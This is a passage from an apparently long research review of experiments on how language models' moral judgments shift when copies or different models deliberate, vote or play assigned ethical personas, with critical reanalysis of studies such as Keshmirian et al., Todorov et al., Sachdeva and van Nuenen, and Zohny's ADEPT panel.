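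These results come from one small model, which the researchers trained only once in each configuration, but two variants of the training both made verdicts steadier without improving judgment. Since the model always judged itself, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues can't say whether an independent judge would have avoided the problem. They also tried putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt instead. That cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options to 2.1% and the share that sided with the storyteller to 26.8%, but the model accepted the user's questionable premises in 29.0% of cases.

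## Experiments on moral dilemmas: what changes when models deliberate

People tend to be more willing to accept harming one person to save several when they discuss a moral dilemma in a group than when they judge it alone. Researchers call this the utilitarian boost, after utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall results. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) tested whether language models show the same effect. Each group consisted of copies of one model, with no personas beyond a name, so the results are directly relevant to deliberation within a single model.

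### Copies that confer accept more harm

The six models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and two reasoning models, Qwen3 32B and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated how acceptable a decision was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

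Some dilemmas were personal, requiring someone to harm another person directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. In the impersonal ones, the harm is indirect, as when someone flips a switch. Groups rated the harmful decision as more acceptable in personal dilemmas (coefficient 0.594), but their ratings did not change significantly in impersonal ones.

The coefficient of 0.594 means that the odds of a rating above any chosen point on the scale are 1.81 times as high in a group as alone (e^0.594 ≈ 1.81). For example, if a model alone rates a certain push at 5 or more in 30% of runs, copies in a group would do so in about 44%.

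| Model | Coefficient, group against solo | Odds of a higher rating multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three. With all models combined, pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. Solo ratings on personal dilemmas were rather disapproving, with model averages ranging from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, below the neutral midpoint of 4.

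One of the published discussions shows how such a shift can build up. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor in wartime will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, or on both if the parent refuses to choose. Two copies of the model discuss whether choosing is acceptable. Their ratings, in order, are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, and then 6 until the end, and one copy goes up to 7 in private. The first two messages contain the main arguments, that the parent acts under duress and that choosing saves one child. Later messages mostly praise the other copy's contribution and repeat these arguments, adding the phrase "moral resilience". After the opening message, neither copy argues for refusing.

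### Where the shift comes from

Keshmirian and colleagues used two psychological questionnaires to look for the mechanism. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale separately measures equal concern for everyone, including strangers, and willingness to use harm as a means, two attitudes that utilitarians combine. The CNI questionnaire varies whether acting or not acting has the better outcome, and whether a moral norm favors the same choice. Researchers use the pattern of answers to estimate how much someone responds to consequences and to norms, and how much they prefer to do nothing. Rokosz and colleagues (2025) had used this approach and attributed the boost in human groups entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences.

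Keshmirian and colleagues concluded that the mechanism in models differs from the human one and varies by model, with groups becoming either less sensitive to norms or more impartial. Their evidence is hard to interpret. They report that equal concern for everyone rose in groups when they pooled the models. But in the results for individual models, the coefficients for equal concern are negative in five of the six, and the coefficients for using harm as a means are positive in five of the six. Taken at face value, this means groups became less impartial and more willing to use people. The signs may be reversed, because elsewhere they describe some negative coefficients as utilitarian increases.

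The CNI results are also less clear than the conclusion suggests. Across all models, responses changed significantly only in cases where acting has the best outcome and also respects the norm, and that change was barely significant (p = 0.045). The researchers interpret it as greater sensitivity to outcomes, similar to the human pattern. But groups could also become more accepting of such actions because they give more weight to norms or favor action in general. The claimed difference from people therefore depends on the results for individual models. For example, GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting of breaking a norm when doing so brought the best results.

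The models became less utilitarian in some dilemmas. GPT-4.1 and Gemma groups moved away from the utilitarian answer when the harm came from failing to act, with coefficients of −1.92 and −1.05 respectively. Qwen 2.5 groups did so when the harm came from acting.

The tone of the arguments also changed. An emotion classifier labeled 39% of solo arguments as disgust but only 19% of group arguments, while the neutral share rose from 37% to 51%. This resembles an explanation psychologists have proposed for human groups, that being with others reduces stress and negative emotion. In models, however, the change in tone may only mean that text addressed to a colleague is more polite than text about a killing.

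The biggest gap in the design is that a solo model answered once, while each copy in a group returned to the question for six rounds. The study had no condition in which a copy revised its answer alone, like the one Bertalanič and Fortuna used for factual questions, so we can't tell whether the shift came from the conversation or from the repeated attempts. The prompts also differed, since only the group prompt set consensus as the goal and invited the model to adjust its opinion.

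Such differences in wording can change a model's answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a report that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers than a reasoning model to the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. It found that GPT-4o's low rate reflected safety refusals triggered by the phrasing "Should I...?" When asked instead whether the action was morally permissible, all four models tested converged on the utilitarian answer. A change of wording can thus shift answers in the same direction as the shift Keshmirian and colleagues found in groups.

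### An improvement, a distortion or neither

The shift is arguably an improvement. In the wartime dilemma, refusing to choose kills both children, so a rating of 2 for saving one of them looks more like a reflex than a judgment. Keshmirian and colleagues expected safety training to make models especially sensitive to direct harm, and Himmelreich's results show that such training can stop a model from answering. Discussion might help a model get past this reflex and weigh the details of the case.

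Keshmirian and colleagues worry, by contrast, that a group of models could become readier to sacrifice one patient for others and give doctors advice that violates the duty to do no harm, even if each model had passed a safety test alone. Copies of one model also add no independent information. The later part of the wartime discussion looks much like a person becoming surer after hearing their own argument six times, without having learned anything.

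The third view, which seems the most defensible, is that the experiment cannot support either label. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so a rating of 5 isn't more correct than a rating of 3. The resemblance to human groups doesn't settle the matter, since a similar shift in people may itself be for better or worse. Even a convinced utilitarian would have trouble calling the change an improvement, because GPT-4.1 and Gemma moved the other way when the harm came from inaction. The results do establish that a model's solo answers are a poor guide to the answers its copies will give together.

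The nurse's case is closer to the impersonal dilemmas. The colleague may lose their job if reported, but nobody has to injure anyone. So these results give little reason to expect that a discussion among neutral copies would make the model's advice harsher on the colleague.

### One dissenting copy

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that a group's makeup could weaken or strengthen the shift, for instance if its members start from different positions or one of them is assigned to dissent. The closest single-model experiment from 2026, Wang and Koch's *Beyond Sycophancy*, supports the idea that one ally can make a difference. One copy of a model judged a dilemma on a seven-point scale, three more copies argued for positions the researchers had assigned, and the first copy then judged again. The experiment covered seven models and drew on 78 dilemmas, from trolley problems to everyday conflicts.

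The table shows the change in the probability that the first copy assigned to its original answer, for four of the models.

| Model | All three support it | One supports, two oppose | All three oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +0.17 | +0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.32 | +0.39 | +0.25 |
| Phi-4 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

The three more capable models in the table became surer of their first answer when they had one ally against two opponents than when everyone agreed with them. Phi-4 lost confidence with each additional opponent. Wang and Koch conclude that capable models are more independent. But GPT-5.4, which they class as capable, lost 0.38 in confidence under unanimous opposition, about as much as the weaker models. The weaker group had only two models, and both were also older than most of the others.

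Another of their experiments may help explain the gradual climb in the wartime discussion. The model moved 30% to 50% of the way towards the position an argument favored when that position was at most two points from its own, but only 7% to 24% of the way when it was at least four points away. A copy at 2 might therefore move little in response to a direct argument for 6 but still reach 6 in small steps, each prompted by a copy whose position is only slightly higher.

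This is an inference, since Wang and Koch did not test the utilitarian boost. Their copies argued for whichever position they were assigned, and the first copy revised only once. A proper follow-up would have neutral copies discuss the original personal dilemmas, with and without a dissenter, and compare both groups with a copy that revises alone.

### Five models and a car without brakes

*The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, by Todorov, Müller and colleagues, compares a group of models with human verdicts, which Keshmirian and colleagues did not have. The verdicts come from the Moral Machine experiment, in which Awad and colleagues (2018) collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Todorov and colleagues gave 1,000 dilemmas of this type to five different models: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B,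 GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek's chat model. The study is therefore better evidence about mixed groups than about one model split into several voices.

Each model first voted alone. If the votes were not unanimous, the models debated in random order for up to five rounds. They agreed on 36.4% of the dilemmas in the first vote and on 94.7% by the end.

The researchers then measured how strongly each attribute of the potential victims affected the choice. If a group spares humans in 80% of dilemmas between humans and animals, and animals in the other 20%, its preference for humans is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average gap between the models' preferences and human ones over nine attributes was 0.209 for the first votes and 0.315 after debate, so by this measure the debate moved the models' preferences further from those of people.

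The next table shows preferences derived from Todorov and colleagues' figures for each model, and its last column gives the change in distance they report. A positive preference is in the same direction as the human one.

| Attribute | People | First votes | After debate | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.95 | +0.338 |
| Obeying or breaking the law | 0.35 | −0.41 | −0.64 | +0.237 |
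| Number of lives | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.91 | +0.195 |
| Social status | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.18 | +0.159 |
| Passengers or pedestrians | 0.10 | −0.38 | −0.48 | +0.103 |
| Fitness | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | +0.063 |
| Swerving or staying on course | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 | +0.028 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.061 |
| Gender | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.107 |

Todorov and colleagues explain the result by "debate-induced extremization", in which graded preferences turn into simple rules such as always saving humans. That fits the first and third rows well. It doesn't fit social status or fitness, where the models moved away from people's judgments because their preferences became weaker. After debate, they were less inclined to save a doctor over a homeless person. This counts as a loss on the measure used, though many people would call it progress.

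The improvement on gender has the opposite problem, in that the first votes treated men and women almost equally and the debate brought the models closer to people by giving them a preference for one sex. This improvement may also be due to chance, since the margin of error with one group decision on each of 155 gender dilemmas is about 0.16, which is larger than the whole preference. The improvement on age is also too small to rule out chance.

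The figures for obeying the law look suspicious. They imply that the models preferred to save people crossing illegally. But in a discussion printed in the paper, four of the five models vote from the start to save three elderly people crossing on green over three children crossing on red, and they give respect for the law as a reason. If the sign of this attribute is wrong, the overall distances fall to about 0.13 before debate and 0.24 after. The increase stays at 0.106, so a mistake here would not undermine the main result.

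### Would a simple vote have done the same?

A bigger problem is that the comparison changes both whether the models discuss the dilemma and how their votes are counted. The "before" figure pools 5,000 individual votes, while the "after" figure uses 1,000 group decisions. If four of the five models vote to save the humans in every dilemma, the pooled preference for humans is 0.6, but a majority vote saves them every time, for a preference of 1. The preference becomes more extreme without any discussion, because the minority's votes no longer count.

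The published figures allow a rough estimate of what a majority of the first votes would have produced. If the models vote independently, the preference for humans rises from 0.61 to about 0.93, nearly the 0.95 that followed debate. The preference for saving more lives rises from 0.71 to 0.96, which is higher than after debate. Over all nine attributes, the estimated distance from people's preferences is about 0.36, compared with 0.315 after debate.

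The estimate assumes that the models vote independently, but models that find the same dilemmas easy will tend to vote together, and a majority vote then sharpens their preferences less. The estimate can't show that voting would have been worse than debating, but it shows that counting votes could account for all of the increase in distance. Todorov and colleagues kept the first votes, so tallying the actual majorities would show whether it does.

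However, majority voting does not fully explain the effect of the discussions. On social status, the same estimate gives a majority preference of about 0.58, but the debate reduced it to 0.18. GPT-4.1 mini changed its vote in 25.4% of dilemmas but started in the minority in only 16.0%, so it must sometimes have started in the majority and then switched. Perhaps some preferences were harder to defend in writing than to vote for.

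Most changes of vote still went towards the majority. The odds of a model changing its vote were about 27 times as high if it started in the minority. In the dilemma with the children, only Qwen voted to save them at first. By the second round of debate, Llama was defending its own position by noting that "the consensus among most agents leans towards option A", and Qwen eventually switched to the majority's position.

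Todorov and colleagues avoid calling the group's decisions morally worse. They also note that the human figures come from individuals who decided alone. People might also have moved away from those figures if they had discussed the dilemmas first.

### Who revises, and who speaks first

The car dilemmas are artificial, and the models agree quickly on many of them. For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) started with 3,272 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated these posts in pairs and in threes, choosing among five verdicts. Their instructions were to find the correct verdict and not to change theirs merely to reach consensus. This study also tested different models rather than copies of one.

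The first format followed the usual debate protocol, with both models answering at the same time in each of up to four rounds. The researchers report revision rates as shares of all 1,000 cases, including those in which the models agreed from the start and had nothing to revise. The last column gives the same revisions as a share of the cases in which the models initially disagreed.

| Model and opponent | Revised, all cases | Revised, cases with initial disagreement |
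|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 against Claude | 3.1% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 against Gemini | 0.6% | 1% |
| Claude against GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 83% |
| Claude against Gemini | 34.1% | 73% |
| Gemini against Claude | 33.3% | 71% |
| Gemini against GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict. When it and Gemini first disagreed but later reached consensus, they settled on GPT-4.1's original verdict in at least 98% of cases. Against Claude, the figure was at least 87%. GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three towards the people who wrote the posts, finding them not at fault in about 80% of cases, compared with just over half for the other two. Its leniency therefore tended to prevail. This fits the theory of debate, in which a group moves towards the view of whichever member is hardest to persuade.

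The results were different in the second format, where the models spoke in turn and the second read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1, which had seemed not to change its verdicts in the first format, readily followed Claude when Claude spoke first. Nearly 90% of those debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to separate inertia, the pull of a model's own previous verdict, from within-round conformity, the pull of each verdict that others have already given in the same round. The numbers are the factors by which each pull multiplies the odds of choosing a verdict.

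| Model | Own previous verdict | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 would blame both parties in 20% of runs on a post (odds of 1 to 4). If another model has just blamed both, that rises to about 70% (odds of 2.3 to 1). But once GPT-4.1 has given its own verdict, it mostly sticks to it. Its firmness in the first format therefore seems to have come from having already answered rather than from a settled moral view.

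Speaking order also affected the verdicts in groups of three. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the debates ended with a verdict that the writer was not at fault, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Almost every debate among the three ended in consensus, so the effect of order can't be seen from the consensus rate alone.

In multi-persona prompting, the personas also speak in turn. If a single model responds to earlier speakers in its own text as GPT-4.1 responded to Claude, the advice the nurse receives could depend on whether the union representative or the patient's daughter speaks first. Shuffling the personas' order over several runs would be an easy way to check.

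Some of the changes happened before the models exchanged any views. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each model alone, three times per case. Gemini found the writer not at fault in about 27% of cases when alone, but in 51% to 52% in the opening round of a debate, before it had read any other answers. Instructions that described a debate were apparently enough to make it more lenient. GPT-4.1 and Claude gave a similar spread of verdicts in both settings. Anyone who compared solo Gemini only with Gemini after a debate would wrongly attribute this change to the discussion.

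The instructions also affected how readily the models changed position. All three revised more often when a prompt gave consensus the same priority as correctness. Consensus became more common in two of the three pairs, although the researchers write that it did not. The share of debates without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and Claude. Telling the models to prioritize convincing their opponent had the opposite effect in every pair.

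When models came to agree on a verdict, the values they cited also became more similar. The researchers had another model label up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that started with disagreement, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60% when they reached consensus and by 6% to 17% when they didn't. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty. That could mean GPT-4.1's arguments changed their verdicts, or that a model that adopts a verdict also adopts the reasons given with it.

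None of this measures whether the final verdicts were better. A majority verdict would be a weak standard for judging them, since the cases were chosen because people disagree on them.

### Combining verdicts without discussion

If discussion favors the model that changes its answers least or the one that answers first, an alternative is to collect the judgments separately and combine them with a formula. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, using 42,501 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Their main groups had four or five different models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 13B. Without seeing the others' scores, each model scored how acceptable the behavior was from 0 to 1 under each of five moral theories.

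The formula gives more weight to models that seem more reliable, without using an answer key. It assumes that each case is either acceptable or unacceptable under a given theory, and that every model has a typical score for each kind. The calculation has four steps:

1. Guess each model's typical scores.
2. Use them to estimate the probability that each case is acceptable, given all the models' scores.
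3. Use those probabilities to update the typical scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A model has more influence on the result when its scores clearly separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.55 on acceptable cases and 0.27 on unacceptable ones. Llama 2 13B averaged 0.53 and 0.40, so its scores were a weaker guide to whether a case was acceptable.

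To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that gave every case a random score of 0 or 1. Under simple averaging, the fake model agreed with the group's verdicts more than any real one. For example, if four models gave cautious scores that averaged 0.6, a random 0 would lower the group's average to 0.48 and a random 1 would raise it to 0.68, so the random score would decide which side of 0.5 the average fell on. The weighted formula gave the fake model little weight because its scores were unrelated to the other models' scores.

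This is an advantage over averaging. The method also keeps a probability instead of forcing a single verdict, so it can preserve a close division. But like Hu and colleagues' theorem about debate, it assumes the models' errors are independent, so any bias they share makes it overconfident.

Yuan and colleagues' scoring has a similar weakness, because it compares each model with the models' own consensus rather than with human verdicts. GPT-4o mini agreed with the consensus most on average, but it had also helped to define that consensus. Llama 2 13B agreed least, especially on duties and overall consequences, so the researchers adjusted its internal representations of the words for those two theories. Its agreement score on duties rose from 37.7 to 59.0 out of 100, which is an improvement only if the consensus was right. Yuan and colleagues accept this limit and say they aim for coherence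 because they doubt that such dilemmas have objectively correct answers.

They also tried a group of four related models from the Llama family. The consensus was weak, and adjusting Llama 2 7B, the model that agreed with it least, made it agree even less. Copies of a single model have the same typical scores, so the formula would have no basis for giving one more weight than another, and weighting them would add little to repeated sampling. Personas might receive different weights if they scored cases differently. But the formula would give more weight to personas that agreed with the rest, so a persona that alone noticed the risk to the next patient would lose influence.

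## Personas with assigned ethical views, and whether they keep them

When copies of one model have no assigned roles, they tend to start from similar positions. A developer can create disagreement by giving each persona an ethical theory to apply or a group of people to represent. The panel's advice then depends on which views the developer chose and whether each persona still holds its view when the discussion ends.

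### A committee on ventilators

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built ADEPT (the AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit), a panel of personas with assigned ethical views that deliberates on medical ethics. Each persona's file gives its central principle, typical questions, decision criteria and the kinds of argument it avoids. OpenAI's o3 plays all the personas, which make opening statements, reply to one another and vote by secret ballot. The program saves every prompt and answer.

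In the test case, an English hospital network expects 58 patients who need ventilators within 72 hours and has 32 machines. The panel had to choose one of four rules:

1. Give ventilators to the patients with the best chance of survival, reassess them every 48 hours, and move a machine to someone else if a patient's chances fall too far.
2. Rank patients by the same survival score. If several tie for the last machine, draw lots, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for frontline health staff.
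3. Allocate the machines once by the survival score, and never take one away for another patient's benefit.
4. Follow rule 1, but add a point for essential workers.

Zohny ran two debates with six personas each. Four personas took part in both. The first debate also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, who puts relationships and dependence first. The second instead included a legal adviser and a deontologist, who judges actions by duties rather than results.

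| Persona | Vote in the first debate | Vote in the second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Consequentialist | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Rule 2 | Absent |
| Care ethicist | Rule 2 | Absent |
| Deontologist | Absent | Rule 3 |
| Legal adviser | Absent | Rule 2 |

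Both panels chose rule 2 by four votes to two. Zohny describes it as a weighted lottery, but the lottery only breaks ties for the last ventilator, so the rule mostly ranks patients by prognosis. The paper's abstract reports that all four continuing personas changed their final positions, but only three changed their votes. The disability-rights advocate chose rule 2 both times.

Rules 2 and 3 are similar in practice because both rank patients by the same score, and the personas understood both to forbid moving a ventilator from one patient to another. The panels differed more than their identical result suggests, because two members of the first panel voted to allow such moves and nobody on the second did.

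Zohny attributes the shift to the new members. The legal adviser argued that English law does not support withdrawing treatment from one patient to help another. The nurse had wanted that flexibility in the first debate but voted against it in the second. The consequentialist, who judges rules by their results, had estimated in the first debate that rule 1 would save six to nine more people than a fixed allocation. In the second debate it estimated the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and trauma among staff, and concluded that this harm outweighed the benefit of the extra survivors. Zohny found no transparent data behind either calculation and calls the new reasoning "adaptively convenient". The care ethicist's citations of published studies were also inaccurate.

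Like a medical case report, the two debates show what can happen in more detail than a statistic would, but not how often it happens or why. Zohny ran each panel once, at a temperature that lets o3's answers vary. A persona evenly split between two rules will vote differently in two runs half the time, regardless of who else is on the panel. Running each panel 20 or 30 times would show whether the legal adviser's presence changes the nurse's vote.

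The personas also didn't vote before the debate, and o3 didn't answer the question without personas. The agreement on rule 2 could therefore reflect the model's own preference, a possibility Zohny raises. Perhaps o3 leans towards whatever looks fair and uncontroversial, and the panels found different ways to justify it. A human committee can still use the transcripts as a list of objections to check, such as the disability-rights advocate's claim that researchers had validated the survival scores on people without disabilities.

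### The Automated Moral Parliament

An earlier design tried to turn the philosophers' moral parliament into software. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, proposed an Automated Moral Parliament with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models: a generator that writes answers, a modifier that edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores them. The process has four steps:

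1. Each generator answers the question according to its own theory.
2. Each answer passes around the circle, and the other two delegates' modifiers edit it in turn.
3. Every evaluator scores each finished answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the evaluator's theory.
4. The program multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

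The total score for answer Aᵢ is S(Aᵢ) = Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ(Aᵢ), where wⱼ is the credence in theory j and sⱼ is the score from that theory's evaluator. In the paper's example, 20 people on a desert island have to share limited food. The deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares in proportion to the calories people say they need, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs.

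The paper describes delegates who debate and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide, as in the philosophical version. But the process it specifies includes no debate or vote. Instead, it adds up scores weighted by credence, which is closer to maximum expected choiceworthiness, a rival approach that the paper lists as an alternative to the parliament. Bargaining enters only through the proposed training of the modifiers, which rewards edits that score well under all three theories.

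Ouwerx and colleagues anticipated that, under that reward, a deontologist could earn high scores from the others by recommending that someone kill one person to save five. To keep a modifier from becoming a "people pleaser", they proposed giving it the bonus for a winning answer only if the answer also scores above a threshold on the modifier's own theory.

The experiment covered only the scoring; no delegate wrote or edited an answer, so the parliament itself remained a proposal. Evaluators that saw worked examples had a 57.3% lower loss, a measure of error, than a baseline that gave a single score without examples. The examples alone could have taught the model how to use the scale, so the result doesn't show that dividing the evaluation among theories helped.

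### How the cast can decide the verdict

ADEPT's two panels suggest that membership matters, and a much larger experiment measured how much. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used 131 relationship conflicts from Scruples on which human opinion was evenly divided. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B played a sample of 500 personas that combined six traits: age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. They rated who was to blame, from 1 (the person telling the story) to 5 (the other people in it).

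Ideology and personality changed the ratings most, while social class had no significant effect. Personas on the authoritarian right blamed the storyteller most, and those on the libertarian left blamed the storyteller least. Three of the models tended to blame the storyteller whatever the persona, but Qwen more often blamed the other people in the story.

Role play also made GPT-4o harsher on the storyteller. Its average rating was 2.86 without a persona and lower with every group of personas. Role play made Llama and Qwen more lenient.

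Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama to judge the conflicts as an outsider, as the storyteller and as the storyteller's opponent. The largest differences appeared when the models took a side in the story.

| Point of view | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Storyteller | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Switching sides moved the average by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Most personas on a stakeholder panel have a side, so the choice of personas can decide a vote in advance. Suppose that in the nurse's case, a persona speaking for the colleague recommends waiting in 80% of runs, and one speaking for patients does so in 10%. If the panel decides by majority vote, two personas for the colleague and one for patients will recommend waiting about 67% of the time, while two for patients and one for the colleague will do so about 15% of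 the time on the same facts.

Liu and colleagues then had pairs of personas with conflicting ratings argue for up to five turns. They recorded how often each persona's debates ended in agreement, and how often the persona kept its original answer in those debates. Open and agreeable personas reached agreement more often, partly because they were easier to persuade. Personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to keep their original answer.

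Neither figure measures persuasion alone. If a persona reaches agreement in 80% of debates and keeps its answer in 40% of those, 32% of all its debates end in agreement on its answer. For a more stubborn persona that reaches agreement in 50% and keeps its answer in 70% of those, the share is 35%. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, and authoritarian ones did so less often and more slowly. The paper is inconsistent about which personas persuade best, naming the libertarian right in one passage and the libertarian left in another.

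By the end of a debate, the models assigned a higher probability to the rating they gave, whether or not they had changed it. A judge model also found less logic, less emotion and fewer appeals to credibility in their arguments by then. Liu and colleagues describe this as a more tempered style, though it could also mean that the personas were running out of arguments. Changing which persona spoke first had no significant effect on confidence or on the rate of agreement. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that order affected which verdict won, but that is a different outcome, so the two results are compatible.

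Because human opinion on these conflicts was evenly divided, the experiment can't show which set of personas judges best. Zohny acknowledges the same difficulty for ADEPT in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, writing that the choice of personas "drives everything" and that some injustices may never come up if the right persona is missing. One precaution is to run several sets of personas and report how often the verdict changes. A recommendation that stays the same across most sets at least doesn't depend on who chose the personas, though it could still reflect a bias in the model that generates them all.

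### Variety without characters

If a panel is meant to bring in more considerations, a developer can instead supply them directly. Russo, Nozza and colleagues tried this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2026) with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", with 51,776 human verdicts and the reasons people gave. A model reworded the stories, making the tested models less likely to recognize them from training.

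Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the reasons into 60 kinds, such as honesty, care and autonomy. The models drew on a much narrower range than people did. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

Dynamic Moral Profiling corrects for this by sampling values. For example, if a dilemma is about family finances, the program estimates how likely people are to cite each value on that topic, starting from the frequencies across all topics. It then draws a small set of values with weights, such as honesty at 0.5, care at 0.3 and fairness at 0.2, and asks the model to judge the case in light of them. It repeats this with new draws until it has as many answers as there are human verdicts.

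The main result is that Dynamic Moral Profiling brought the model's verdicts closer to people's. For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues calculated the gap between the share of people who found the behavior acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. The gap averaged 22 percentage points with the best alternative method, a council of different models, and 8 with Dynamic Moral Profiling. The paper's introduction describes this 64.3% reduction as better alignment with human values, but it measures agreement on verdicts. On 300 dilemmas that were not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a 54.2% reduction.

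Personas did less well. When the prompts gave the model an age and gender typical of the forum's users, the gap was about 28 points, similar to that of the Claude models without personas. GPT models without personas had a gap of 25 points. These personas had no ethical views and did not talk to one another, so a panel of ethicists could still do better. But profiles based on six broad moral foundations, such as loyalty and fairness, brought no improvement either. The method seems to need specific values, which is a reason for caution about panels whose members each represent a whole theory.

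The gain might come simply from variation, since a model that gives nearly the same verdict every time will look more like a divided public if anything makes its answers vary. Consistent with this, the largest improvement was in the most divisive dilemmas, where the gap fell from 31 points to 5. But the profiles based on moral foundations also varied from answer to answer without closing the gap, so variation probably isn't the whole explanation. Giving the model value profiles from the wrong topic would be a better control.

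Since a user usually sees only one answer, Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single response and asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary response. Participants preferred the merged response in 51.6% of comparisons. They rated it clearly more pluralistic but about equally useful, so the benefit to a single reader seems small.

### Holding one ethical stance

A panel of personas with different ethical theories makes sense only if each persona applies its theory fairly consistently across cases. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that models contradict themselves in up to 78% of comparisons even within one school of thought.

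The researchers wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts suggesting deontological reasoning, three suggesting utilitarian reasoning and three suggesting virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Three small open models answered the prompts. With help from Gemini and human annotators, the researchers translated the answers into formal logic and compared the three answers from each set in pairs.

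| School of thought | Contradictory pairs, out of 36 | Highest rate in one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 (25%) | 78% |
| Utilitarianism | 7 (19%) | 33% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 (8%) | 22% |

The 78% is seven of the nine pairs for the dementia scenario under deontology. The paper gives higher averages than the table for utilitarianism (22%) and virtue ethics (about 14%), but its results for the individual models add up to the table's numbers.

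Even these numbers are weak evidence about assigned personas, because the prompts never named a theory or gave the model a role. Two of the deontological prompts also contained opposing objections, one that lying breaks a universal duty to tell the truth, and the other that telling the truth neglects a duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both ended with "Is this morally correct?", so the model was judging the lie in one case and the truth in the other.

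Some of the contradictions are also slight. In the paper's main example, the verdict depends on motives and consequences in one of Llama's answers, and on weighing honesty against harm in another. A person could reasonably believe both. The study is better evidence that framing affects moral answers than that a model instructed to argue as a Kantian will stop arguing as one.

Training may establish a stance more firmly than a prompt can. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Mistral 7B on answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time to rob a store. A larger model had rewritten the answers to follow one of four sets of principles. Three were based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth, which the researchers call "subordinate", was based on the view that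 an AI should defer to human authority.

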